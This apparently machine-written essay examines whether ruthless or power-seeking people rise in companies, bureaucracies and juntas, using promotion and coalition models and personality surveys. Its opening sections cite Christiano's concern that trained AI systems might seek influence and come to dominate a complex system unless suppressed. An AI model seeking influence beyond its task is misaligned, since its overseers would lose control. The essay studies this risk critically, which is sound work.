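# Do Power-Seeking People and Factions Win Out in Human Organizations, and Does the Pattern Carry Over to AI?

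## The claim that power-seekers win out, and what would count as evidence

Many people believe that ambitious and ruthless people tend to end up in charge of companies, political parties and government offices. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested parts of this belief. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on it, because they suspect that whatever helps such people rise has a counterpart in how engineers train AI systems.

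Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend), put the claim in general form in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote about patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as "organisms, corrupt bureaucrats, companies obsessed with growth". Once such patterns exist, they tend to gain influence, so they can come to dominate a large complex system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them".

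That condition is easy to overlook, but it makes the claim hard to test. Human organizations are full of competition and suppression: rivals want the same post, auditors read the accounts, voters and courts remove people, and colleagues stop helping someone who has cheated them. Christiano's claim is consistent with a study finding that ruthless people rise faster than others, but also with one finding that they don't, since the checks may have worked. Testing it requires measuring how much ruthlessness helps people rise in organizations with ordinary checks, and how much more it helps where checks are weak.

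Tobias Baumann made roughly this objection in the discussion under *What failure looks like*. He wrote that people and companies seek influence all the time, and that this does harm, but others can usually keep it in check to some degree. But Christiano thinks such suppression works only while the people doing it understand the situation better than the influence-seeker does.

### Power, power-seeking and selection

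*Power* here means the capacity to influence others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. The definition follows *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020), which separates power from success. A lawyer, for example, can have a prestigious job and a high salary but little say in her own firm. Christiano prefers the word "influence", partly to avoid a debate about what power is, but he counts control of the military as a central example, so he does not mean charm or persuasiveness.

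*Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep power beyond what one's assigned task requires. A manager who hires two more people because the workload has doubled is doing her job, but if she hires them because a bigger department has more influence in budget meetings, she is seeking power. The hiring may look identical on paper in both cases, which is one reason researchers so often measure personality instead.

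*Selection* has a technical sense that is wider than choice. The geneticist George Price set it out around 1971 in a manuscript published only after his death, as Price (1995), *The Nature of Selection*. In this sense, selection has happened when a process turns one set of things into a corresponding set, and the amount of each thing that comes through depends, other than by chance, on some property of it. Picking at random therefore does not count, which Price illustrates with "Selected Eggs" taken from the crate at random. Selection in promotion requires candidates who differ, a *selector* that decides who advances, and unequal advancement that depends on how they differ.

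A selector can favour a property without meaning to. Price gives the example of a prospector who picks ore for its easily seen gold in a place where silver occurs alongside gold, and so collects silver he never looked for. In the same way, bosses who promote people for seeming confident could fill senior posts with bullies, if bullies tend to seem confident. Selection also doesn't imply improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, point out that a dictator who eliminates the most efficient firms is also selecting.

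A selector can be a boss, an electorate or a piece of software. A current AI system is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Engineers choose a score, the *training objective*, and a program works out which small changes to the numbers would raise it, makes them, and repeats this many times. Christiano sums up much of machine learning as "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". He fears that a system seeking influence would score well because scoring well is a good way to get influence.

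Promotion does not by itself pass on traits, as natural selection requires, and this affects how far power-seeking could spread. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) quotes Richard Lewontin's standard summary of those requirements: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. Promotion can meet a version of the first two conditions, but promoting a manager does not produce new managers who resemble them. Hodgson and Knudsen call this process subset selection, and note that it uses up variation and eventually halts unless something else supplies more. In an office, new recruits supply it. So ruthlessness does not build up from one generation of managers to the next unless bosses pick successors who resemble them, or newcomers copy what they see rewarded.

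### Persons, factions and whole organizations

Christiano's examples mix individuals, such as a corrupt bureaucrat, with organizations, such as a company obsessed with growth. A *faction* is an intermediate level, a group inside an organization whose members help one another advance.

Hodgson and Knudsen count a group as a unit that selection can act on when it interacts with its surroundings as a whole and its parts depend on its survival. A firm facing bankruptcy qualifies fairly well, since its routines mostly disappear with it. A faction qualifies to the extent that its members rise and fall together. For example, a minister and the thirty people he placed belong to one unit if his fall ends their careers, but not if they all soon find new patrons.

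Evidence about one level does not carry over to another, and the results can even be opposite. A bully may win every promotion in a company that then fails because of him, while a company run by mild, cooperative people may take over its competitors. The best-known thesis about organizations, Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", holds that a small leadership eventually controls every large organization, but it does not require the leaders to be unusually ruthless.

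### Four routes to a ruthless boss

Suppose an office hires 100 recruits. Twenty years later, ten of them hold the senior posts, and six of those ten are ruthless. Outside the office, about one person in five is ruthless. (All these numbers are invented.) This result could have come about in at least four ways.

| Route | Ruthless among the 100 recruits | Who reaches a senior post | What happens afterwards | Ruthless among the final ten |
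|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 60 | 6 ruthless, 4 others | Nothing | 6 |
| Promotion | 20 | 6 ruthless, 4 others | Nothing | 6 |
| Change in office | 20 | 2 ruthless, 8 others | 4 of the others become ruthless | 6 |
| Retention | 20 | 6 ruthless, 24 others, over the years | 20 of the others leave | 6 |

In the entry history, the job attracted ruthless people, but the bosses ignored ruthlessness when deciding promotions and promoted one in ten of both the ruthless recruits and the rest. Ruthlessness helped people get promoted only in the promotion history, where 30% of the ruthless recruits were promoted, compared with 5% of the rest. A visitor could not tell from meeting the ten seniors which history had produced them.

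Price's mathematics shows what one would have to know. Give each recruit a value $x_i$, which is 1 for a ruthless recruit and 0 for any other, and a value $e_i$, which is 1 for a recruit who ends up in a senior post and 0 for one who does not. Write $\bar e$ for the share who end up there and $\Delta X$ for the change in the share of ruthless people between the recruits and the seniors. Then, in the form that Hodgson and Knudsen give,

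$$\bar e\,\Delta X = \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, x_i) + \mathrm{E}(e_i\,\Delta x_i)$$

The covariance term measures selection, meaning whether ruthless people were more likely to get through. The other term measures how much those who got through changed along the way. In the promotion history, the left side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, all of it from the covariance term. In the change-in-office history, the left side is also 0.04, but the covariance is zero and the whole amount comes from four people who became more ruthless. In the entry history, every term is zero because the difference arose before the first count. The retention history gives the same figures as the promotion history, so separating the two also requires a record of who left and when.

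Of the four routes, promotion is clearly selection by the organization. Retention combines selection by the organization with self-selection, since some people are purged and others resign in disgust. Entry is mostly self-selection by applicants, although a hiring panel can strengthen or reverse its effect. The fourth route, change in office, does not involve selection.

Organizational psychologists have had a scheme close to this since the 1980s. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarize Benjamin Schneider's cycle of attraction, selection and attrition, in which an organization attracts similar people, hires people like those it has, and loses the misfits. Schneider wanted to explain why an organization's members grow alike, so his scheme doesn't cover how holding office changes a person. The review *Do the People Make the Place?* (2026) reports that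 321 studies built their hypotheses on the theory, but only 77 of them tested any part of it.

Economists who study politicians draw a similar line between supply and demand. The model in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection* treats the quality of politicians as depending on what voters want and on how the burden of running for office differs between good and bad candidates. Discerning voters could still get poor leaders if decent people find campaigning unbearable. In *Political Selection*, Besley (2005) likewise holds that chance and personality leave room for institutions to influence who rises.

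In *Corruptible*, the political scientist Brian Klaas puts most weight on who seeks power, arguing that it attracts corruptible people. He describes an experiment in which students rolled a die 42 times and reported their own scores, with more money for more sixes. In India, where the civil service has a reputation for bribery, the students who cheated leaned towards a civil service career, while in Denmark the honest students did. If that is right, whether someone seeks a post depends as much on the organization as on the person. Kling, in *Can We Pick Better Leaders?*, cites Klaas's example of a homeowners' association, whose presidency looks like a chore to everyone except people who want to control their neighbours.

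In Sean Carroll's interview *Brian Klaas on Power and the Temptation of Corruption*, Klaas said the evidence is very strong both that corruptible people seek power and that power changes people. He also called laboratory versions of power "somewhat flimsy", since no experimenter can make someone a president or a chief executive. That criticism is fair, particularly for experiments on how power changes people, because the change presumably takes years.

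The difference affects which remedy will work. An organization whose problem is who applies should advertise differently. According to Klaas, New Zealand's police did this with comic recruitment videos meant for people who did not crave a badge and a gun. New advertisements will do little for an organization whose bosses reward bullying.

### Ambition and the willingness to manipulate

The term "power-seeker" can refer to people who are ambitious, meaning they want a higher post and work for it, or to people who are willing to manipulate, meaning they will deceive, bully or use others to get there. Many people have one trait without the other, and the evidence on the two differs.

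Anderson and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe political behaviour at work as knowing who has influence and building alliances with them, which a person can do honestly and for the organization's benefit. To study manipulation, they look at *disagreeableness*, the tendency to be quarrelsome, callous, selfish and deceitful. It is the low end of agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They compare it with extraversion, another of the five, which covers sociability, energy and assertiveness. In their data, extraverts gained more power over the years, but disagreeable people did not.

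Extraversion is only a stand-in for ambition, since a person may be sociable and assertive without wanting to run anything, or quiet and very ambitious. Still, the split in the results shows the problem with treating ambition and manipulativeness as the same trait. It is close to a truism that ambitious people get more promotions, since they apply for more of them. The worrying claim is that *manipulative* people get more promotions, and evidence about ambition does not support it. Christiano's wording makes the two claims easy to confuse, because "influence-seeking" includes honest ambition while "corrupt bureaucrats" suggests manipulation.

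### What a fair test needs

The usual evidence for the worrying claim is a list of famous tyrants, or of chief executives who shouted at people. Such a list omits the ruthless people who never rose to power. In the promotion history above, ruthlessness multiplied a recruit's chances by six, yet 14 of the 20 ruthless recruits never reached a senior post. In the entry history, where ruthlessness helped nobody, 54 of 60 never did. Both histories leave six ruthless leaders for biographers to write about, so a list of such leaders can't show whether ruthlessness helped them. Klaas illustrates the gap with the statistician Abraham Wald, whom Allied commanders asked during the Second World War where to put more armour on their planes. They had mapped the bullet holes on the planes that came back, but Wald realised that they needed to worry about the holes on the planes that had not returned.

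Hodgson and Knudsen likewise argue, in general terms, that a bare record of who survived, which they call *sorting*, does not show why they survived. For example, wolverines and avalanches both kill reindeer, but a reindeer's speed is likely to matter much only against wolverines.

People also notice tyrants after they have gained power, which may already have changed them. So a good test measures the trait before people's careers begin and their rank or power years later. It follows everyone who started, including those who never advanced, so that the ruthless can be compared with similar people who started at the same time. Anderson and colleagues add that the study should cover many kinds of organization, look at how people behave at work as well as where they end up, and ask colleagues who has influence, because job titles can mislead.

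The study should also be large. Anderson and colleagues planned one of their studies around 200 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. A study of that size could easily miss a weaker effect, and weak effects may still matter if they repeat. If ruthless people are 1.2 times as likely as others to win each promotion, they are 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as likely to win five in a row.

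Even a study with all these features covers only how people gain power. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep it. Answering that requires records of which leaders stayed in power, which were forced out, and who forced them out.

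## Formal models of promotion and coalition

The 1.2-to-one advantage at each of five promotions is an invented example. Personality researchers usually report correlations instead, and a short calculation gives the effect of a weak correlation over a career.

### Weak preferences over several promotions

Suppose bosses score every candidate and promote the top tenth. Let r be the correlation between that score and some trait, such as callousness, and suppose both follow a bell curve. The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. About 2.3% of people lie more than two standard deviations above the average. Candidates in the top tenth score 1.755 standard deviations above average, and a candidate's expected trait level is r times his score. The average trait level among those who advance therefore rises by

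$$\Delta X = 1.755\,r$$

This is Price's covariance term again, divided by the share of candidates who advance.

If r = 0.07, a weak correlation like those found in surveys of personality and rank, the people promoted in one round are on average 0.12 standard deviations more callous than the candidates as a whole, a difference too small for colleagues to notice. A candidate two standard deviations above average has a 12% to 13% chance of promotion, compared with 10% overall. After three independent rounds, which one recruit in a thousand survives, average callousness is 0.37 standard deviations higher than among the original recruits. The share of very callous people, those at least two standard deviations above the original average, has more than doubled from 2.3% to about 5%, though they are still a small minority.

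The effect depends heavily on how selective each promotion is.

| Share promoted each round | Rise in the trait per round (r = 0.07) | Rise after three rounds | Share above two standard deviations after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 7.5% |

The share of very callous people at the top depends even more on r. If r is 0.20, the correlation that Anderson and colleagues planned their study to detect, about one person in six at the top would be very callous after three rounds of promoting the top tenth.

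This arithmetic can easily overcount. A survey that compares workers' personalities with their current rank already reflects every promotion they have won, so treating its correlation as the effect of a single promotion and applying it three times counts the same advantage three times. Applied once, a correlation of 0.07 with final rank means that the top one in a thousand are 0.24 standard deviations more callous than average, and about 4% of them are very callous. The figure is also 0.24 if successive bosses simply repeat one another's impressions, because three rounds of selection on the same score are equivalent to one stricter round. Errors in personality questionnaires, by contrast, make a real association look weaker than it is.

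### Contests for a few top posts

Candidates can often choose how much risk to take. Suppose 1,000 equally able candidates compete for ten posts. Nine hundred play safe, and the other hundred make bolder bets, so that their results have the same average but twice the spread. If the ten best results win, the bold candidates can expect to take about eight of the ten posts. Each of them has a 7.9% chance of winning, compared with 0.24% for a cautious candidate. The bold candidates also produce about eight of the ten worst results, but the people with those results are not promoted.

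If there were 100 posts instead of ten, the bold candidates would take only about a quarter of them, so gambling helps mainly when posts are scarce. The bold winners have shown no special ability, and on average they will do no better in the new job than the cautious candidates would have. Where candidates do differ in ability, a longer track record helps the boss see who is more able, because luck averages out over the years.

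All this requires a boss who looks only at who came out ahead. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained why a sensible firm might want one. In their model two workers compete for a fixed winner's prize $W_1$ and a fixed loser's prize $W_2$, and the margin of victory makes no difference. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, $\mu$, which he can raise at a cost, and luck. He invests in skill until the cost of a little more, $C'(\mu)$, equals what it adds to his expected prize:

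$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

Here $g(0)$ measures how likely luck is to leave two equally skilled workers nearly level, which is when a little extra skill decides the contest. Workers invest more when the gap between the prizes is bigger and less when luck plays a bigger role. If the spread of luck doubles, $g(0)$ halves, and the firm has to double the gap to get the same investment.

Lazear and Rosen modeled promotion as a contest to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills have not. The salary is a prize that makes everyone below him work harder for years in the hope of winning it. They thought such contests suit jobs in which output is expensive to measure but a boss can still tell who did better. Companies therefore pay salesmen by their sales and let executives compete for promotion. Under their assumptions the contest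 is efficient, but it does not find the better worker, because the two workers are identical. They invest equally, and each wins half the time.

Lazear and Rosen gave workers no choice over the spread of their results, but later economists did. *Grind or Gamble?* summarizes Hvide's 2002 conclusion that contestants who can raise the spread at no cost end up with low average performance and high spread. In the equation above, more luck makes effort less decisive, so both contestants can ease off. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes the same outcome for two rational players, and adds that overconfident players, who overestimate their own contribution, sometimes take less risk.

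So a winner who gambled need not have an unusual personality. Boldness distinguishes winners from the other candidates only when most candidates are cautious. When everyone gambles, promotion becomes more random, which is bad for the firm but gives ruthless candidates no particular advantage.

Some economists conclude that firms could choose better people by making competition less fierce. Fang and Noe (2021), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, show that when many people compete for a few promotions, they adopt high-risk strategies, which weakens the link between performance and ability. *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003) likewise finds that a contest may select better when it has few contestants and limits their quality. But *Skewing the odds*, which limits what each contestant can achieve, finds that weak contestants don't always gamble. If they are much weaker than their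 rivals, they settle for safe performances that never beat a strong rival, and the contest always picks the most able. Whether a contest rewards recklessness therefore depends on details that an outsider would struggle to observe, such as how unequal the candidates are.

Contests favour ruthlessness more directly when candidates can hurt each other. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a worker's chance of winning depends only on the difference between his output and his rival's, so spoiling one unit of the rival's work would help him as much as producing one more unit himself. Workers in the model cannot sabotage each other, but real colleagues can, and a scrupulous candidate will only try to raise his own output.

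### Hayek and Tullock on who rises in a bureaucracy

The best-known argument that bad people rise is Friedrich Hayek's chapter "Why the Worst Get on Top", in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek was writing about totalitarian states, and few organizations meet his premises. The rulers want to direct a whole society towards one plan, which many people will resist, so they need force. They also need a large, united following, and Hayek thought it easiest to build one from people without firm views of their own and to hold it together with a common enemy. Carrying out the plan then involves cruelty and deceit, so only officials willing to take part advance.

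Given these premises, ruthlessness is a qualification for the job, and its correlation with the promotion score would be far above 0.07. A secret police force or a criminal gang plausibly meets the premises, but a tax office or a hospital does not, because a kind person can do nearly all the work there. In *Inside Leviathan*, Haeffele and Hobson read Hayek's argument more broadly, crediting him with the view that people who seek power over others are likely to do well in political bureaucracies. That broader claim needs a reason for bosses to reward power-seeking in offices where the work doesn't require it.

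Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the American foreign service, offered a possible reason in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). As Haeffele and Hobson tell it, he assumed that officials want promotion and prestige as much as anyone else, and their superiors decide who gets them. A government office has no prices or profits to show which work was useful, so superiors reward flattery, seniority and popularity instead. Subordinates learn to agree with the boss. Some also get ahead by taking credit for their colleagues' work or refusing to help them. Tullock thought that committees and meetings partly restrain this, because a private agenda is harder to push through a group that has to reach consensus.

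Lazear and Rosen also start from the difficulty of measuring output, but their contest encourages skill while Tullock's encourages flattery, because the bosses in the two models see different things. Lazear and Rosen's boss can tell who produced more, though not whether skill or luck was responsible. Tullock's boss sees mainly how his subordinates behave towards him. Tullock's model fits a policy ministry and the head office of a large company, where nobody can say how much one planner added to profits. It fits a sales team badly, since anyone can count its sales. Haeffele and Hobson accept that firms suffer more from bureaucratic problems as they grow, though they think profit and loss eventually constrain even the largest.

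Tullock's argument, though, gives less support than it seems to for the idea that promotion favours ruthless people. Flattery may take some deceit, but a flatterer is not necessarily a bully, and seniority favours only those who stay. Tullock also stressed how hard it is for a government to fire or demote anyone, or even to deny a routine promotion. That would keep bullies in their posts, but if nearly everyone moves up, promotion hardly selects for anything. At a promotion rate of 90%, three rounds raise the share of very callous people only from 2.3% to 2.5%. Haeffele and Hobson treat the theory as a description of a representative official, and one of them recalls meeting many well-intentioned colleagues in a federal agency.

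### Coalitions that expel their strongest member

Contenders at the top of a ruling party or military junta may have no boss to promote them. They select one another instead, mostly by expelling rivals. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In the simplest version, each member has a fixed amount of power, such as troops under his command. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel the others, who lose their power for good. Members want above all to stay in, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible. They cannot make binding promises, and they all think ahead.

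A group of three members with powers 3, 4 and 5 is stable, although any two of them could overpower the third. Members 3 and 4 together hold 7 of the 12 units of power, so they could expel member 5. But member 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining 7 units and could expel member 3. Member 3 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. Member 5 can't act alone because it holds less than half of the total.

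Now a member with power 10 joins, which brings the total to 22. The original trio has 12 units, a majority, and its members know they will be safe with one another once the newcomer has gone, so they expel him. He can't prevent this by offering some of them an alliance, because he would hold a majority in any smaller group he belonged to. With 4 and 5 as allies, for example, he would hold 10 of 19 units and could expel them both. If he had more than 12 units, he could expel all three and rule alone.

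Even a weak newcomer can lead to the removal of the strongest member. If someone with power 2 joins the original trio, the members with power 2, 3 and 4 together hold 9 of the 14 units. They form a stable trio for the same reason as before, and each gets a larger share of power there than in any other stable group, so they remove the member with power 5.

All the members in this model are equally ruthless, so it cannot show ruthless people winning out over less ruthless ones. It does show how competition can hold influence-seekers in check, as Christiano's condition allows, even when none of them has any scruples. Each member spares the others because he might be expelled next. But this protection depends on the members not trusting each other. If 3 and 4 were brothers, or could sign a contract that a court would enforce, they could expel 5 and live safely together. It also depends on everyone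 knowing how strong the others are, which seems unlikely in a junta.

The historical record fits parts of this picture. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on authoritarian regimes, Egorov and Sonin (2026) cite an argument that "winner-take-all" misdescribes many of these regimes, since rival factions often balance each other, with none able to win. Such a balance does not necessarily protect the ruler. They also cite a count in which coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

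### Loyal deputies and competent ones

A ruler who might fall to a coup has to be careful about whom he promotes. Egorov and Sonin's "Dictators and Their Viziers" models this problem, and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Their survey contains a short version of the model.

A ruler faces a threat, which is weak with probability $\theta$ and strong otherwise. He relies on a deputy to tell him which it is. The deputy always recognizes a strong threat, but he recognizes a weak one only with probability $\lambda$, which measures his competence. An incompetent deputy raises many false alarms, and the ruler wastes money on defending himself against feeble enemies. But the enemy may also offer the deputy a bribe $b$ to change sides. If the threat is strong, the betrayal succeeds and he keeps the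 bribe. If it is weak, the ruler survives and punishes him at a cost $c$. A deputy who believes that he sees a strong threat will change sides if the bribe is larger than

$$\bar b = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,c\,(1-\lambda)$$

Suppose that weak and strong threats are equally likely and that the punishment is a loss of 10. An incompetent deputy, with $\lambda = 0.2$, knows that he is right only 56% of the time when he thinks the enemy is strong, so he will change sides only for a bribe of more than 8. A competent deputy, with $\lambda = 0.9$, is right 91% of the time and will change sides for anything over 1. Even if the two are equally greedy and equally honest, the incompetent deputy is more loyal because he is less able to tell when treason would benefit him.

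An insecure ruler may therefore prefer a mediocre deputy and put up with the bad advice, because a ruler who has fallen can't punish a disloyal one. In a firm, courts can enforce a contract even after the boss who signed it has left, so the case for mediocre deputies should be weaker there. Egorov and Sonin still suggest, based on one anecdote about one man's motives, that something similar may have happened on Wall Street. After Goldman's board ousted its chief executive, Jon Corzine, in 1999, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers may have concluded that he should surround himself with incompetent loyalists.

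The tests on governments are more substantial, but their results conflict. Egorov and Sonin cite evidence that China's Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. For the period after Mao, one study they cite found that the Communist Party had avoided this problem by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within, while another found that nepotism played a major role in promotions at the very top.

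If the model is right, a skilled schemer should do badly under an insecure ruler, because such a ruler fears deputies who can judge when a plot will succeed. A schemer might do well by hiding this ability, but the model assumes the ruler knows how competent each deputy is. It also leaves out the most obvious form of power-seeking, since a deputy can take an enemy's bribe to betray the ruler but can't seize the throne himself. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja have been working on a model in which a deputy can attempt a palace or military coup.

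### Whether real selectors behave this way

Several mechanisms can lead a dictator to prefer incompetent subordinates. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also tries to explain this preference, but focuses on what a subordinate could get elsewhere. A mediocre minister with no prospects under another ruler has good reason to defend the current one, however well he can judge a plot. A historian who finds a cabinet full of mediocre ministers can't tell from that alone which explanation is correct, or whether the ruler was just a poor judge of people.

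Egorov and Sonin warn against mistaking a convenient game-theoretic model for a description of an actual dictatorship. They write that a game between a dictator and one subordinate represents a regime about as well as a game between a principal and an agent represents a firm. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the viziers paper called it a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

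The promotion models have the same weakness. They can't establish whether bosses look only at results, whether candidates can gamble with little to lose, or whether a ministry's superiors reward flattery. They also can't determine the value of r. At 0.07 a ruthless minority grows slowly, at 0.20 it becomes conspicuous within three promotions, and if r is negative it shrinks. Only data on real people and their ranks can show which of these is usual.

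## Surveys that compare personality with rank

Most estimates of r come from surveys in which researchers ask people about their personality and compare the answers with how senior they are. Psychologists have published meta-analyses, which average the results of separate studies, for each of the main traits. On average, people with "dark" personalities have at most a slight advantage in becoming leaders, and much of it may come from confidence and sociability rather than ruthlessness.

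### The dark triad and what a correlation means

The surveys mostly concern narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad* credits Paulhus and Williams with naming these traits the *dark triad* in 2002. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and want admiration. Machiavellians are cynical about other people and believe that manipulating them works. Psychopathic people lack empathy and remorse and tend to be impulsive. Everyone has each trait to some degree, and most of the surveys cover ordinary workers and students, not people with a clinical diagnosis.

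Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. If a trait and rank both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.10, someone in the upper half on the trait has a 53% chance of being in the upper half on rank, compared with 47% for someone in the lower half. At a correlation of 0.30, the chances are 60% and 40%.

A correlation between dark traits and rank doesn't show which of the four routes brought people with those traits to the top, because promotion, change in office and retention would all produce one. Entry alone would leave juniors as ruthless as seniors, so it would not produce a correlation in a survey of a single workplace, but it would in a survey that also included people outside it.

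### Psychopathy

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined research on psychopathy and leadership from 92 samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders or be seen as leaders, but slightly less effective at leading. Psychopathic tendencies also had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire followers and help them develop.

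*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a community survey of 3,387 people, found that the number of leadership positions a person had held correlated weakly (0.13) with their total psychopathy score. This probably isn't a correlation with final rank. The number of positions barely correlated with income (0.07), which suggests that many of them were minor, and people with high psychopathy scores had slightly lower incomes and clearly less education. If 0.13 were the correlation with final rank, the arithmetic used earlier for callousness would put about 6% of the top one in a thousand more than two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, compared with 2.3% of everyone.

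Landay and colleagues also found that psychopathic tendencies in men had a weak positive correlation with both emergence and effectiveness. In women, they had almost no correlation with emergence and a negative one with effectiveness. In Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Harms calls this a double standard and says that "men are getting away with it". That is plausible, because the effectiveness scores are mostly the opinions of supervisors, colleagues and subordinates, who may judge the same behavior more harshly in women. But men and women with the same psychopathy score might also behave differently at work, and the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

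### Narcissism

The link with emergence is better documented for narcissism. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.15). Correcting for unreliable questionnaires and ratings raises it to 0.16.

However, few of these people had risen through an organization. Most were undergraduates who took part in exercises such as a group discussion without an appointed leader, after which others rated how leader-like they had been. In the six samples of working adults, the corrected correlation was 0.12. The correlation was 0.18 where the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 where they had known them longer. This difference could be chance, because only five samples had raters who had known the person longer. If it is real, narcissism should help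 less in a promotion decided by a boss who has known the candidate for several years than in a job interview.

Grijalva and colleagues think that narcissists emerge as leaders because they are extraverted. In their data narcissism correlates 0.55 with extraversion, and an earlier meta-analysis put the correlation between extraversion and emergence at 0.33. If extraversion were the whole story, narcissism would correlate with emergence at 0.55 × 0.33, or 0.18, which is slightly more than the 0.16 they found. Comparing people who are equally extraverted therefore leaves narcissists with no advantage:

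$$\beta = \frac{0.16 - 0.55 \times 0.33}{1 - 0.55^2} \approx -0.03$$

Here $\beta$ is the change in emergence, in standard deviations, when narcissism rises by one standard deviation and extraversion stays the same. The estimate is too close to zero to count as a disadvantage.

This result mainly changes the explanation for why narcissists end up in charge. Because outgoing people tend to be more narcissistic, a group that picks its most outgoing member will pick narcissists more often than chance, even if nobody in it likes narcissism. An organization that wanted fewer narcissistic leaders could start by giving less weight to how people come across in meetings.

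Narcissists do not seem to be better leaders once they have the job. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, the correlation between narcissism and leader effectiveness was 0.02 (interval −0.01 to 0.04). The result depends partly on who rates the leaders.

| Who rated the leader | Samples | Correlation of narcissism with effectiveness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 11 | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
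| Subordinates | 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Supervisors | 19 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Other colleagues | 8 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

Grijalva and colleagues left self-ratings out of their main averages for this reason. In six samples of leaders, they also found signs that supervisors prefer moderate narcissism to very low or very high levels. The effect was tiny and statistically significant in only two of the six samples.

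### Machiavellianism

Machiavellianism is the trait closest to the willingness to manipulate, and the surveys disagree on whether it goes with higher or lower rank. Marbut, Harms and Credé combined 163 samples with 510,925 participants. Dolan (2025) reports in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* that their findings on whether Machiavellians attain leadership were inconsistent. In Marbut's summary, Machiavellians are no less likely than anyone else to get leadership roles or to impress their bosses and coworkers. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) compared leaders with other people on nine traits and found the leaders less Machiavellian and more agreeable. When the analysis considered all the traits together, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who was a leader.

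People who work for Machiavellians dislike it. Dolan reports that the trait explained nearly half of the variation in how followers rated their relationship with the leader, and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. Those figures correspond to correlations of nearly 0.7 and more than 0.5, which are surprisingly high for a personality trait. Part of the reason may be that a follower who hates his boss will call him both manipulative and abusive. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a meta-analysis of a similar question, found signs of this bias: the link between leaders' narcissism and their conduct was stronger when the same follower rated both. Still, followers' unhappiness doesn't seem to keep Machiavellians out of leadership posts.

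Manipulative people may lie on a questionnaire. Marbut told Dolan that Machiavellians "openly admit to such tactics", which partly answers this worry, but those who do lie would show up in the data as decent people. If liars are also good at getting promoted, the surveys will understate how much manipulation helps.

### Where the "one in 25" figure comes from

The best-known claims about psychopaths in business are about how common they are. In 2002 the psychologist Robert Hare, who developed the standard test for psychopathy, said after a talk to Canadian police that some psychopaths are in the boardroom. A journalist heard him, and newspapers around the world repeated the remark. According to later headlines, one chief executive in five is a psychopath. Credé told Medical Xpress that nothing suggests every executive suite is full of psychopaths.

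A lower figure, about 4%, comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak was a consultant to seven American companies, which had picked 203 people for their management development programmes. He interviewed them, watched them at work, talked to the people around them and read their personnel files, then scored them on Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. The checklist has 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse and juvenile delinquency, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Researchers usually count a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. According to the trade magazine MPA, eight of the 203 (3.9%) reached that threshold, compared with 0.2% of the general population. For comparison, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* gives an average of 11.9% for women in criminal justice settings.

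This is a poor estimate for executives in general. Only 21 of the 203 were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, and 45 supervised nobody. With eight cases, sampling error alone leaves a range from about 2% to 8%. The seven companies were clients who knew their consultant was interested in problem employees, and may not be typical. Babiak did all the scoring, and he knew how well each person was doing in the company. He went over some of the scores with Hare, but nobody else scored the same people independently.

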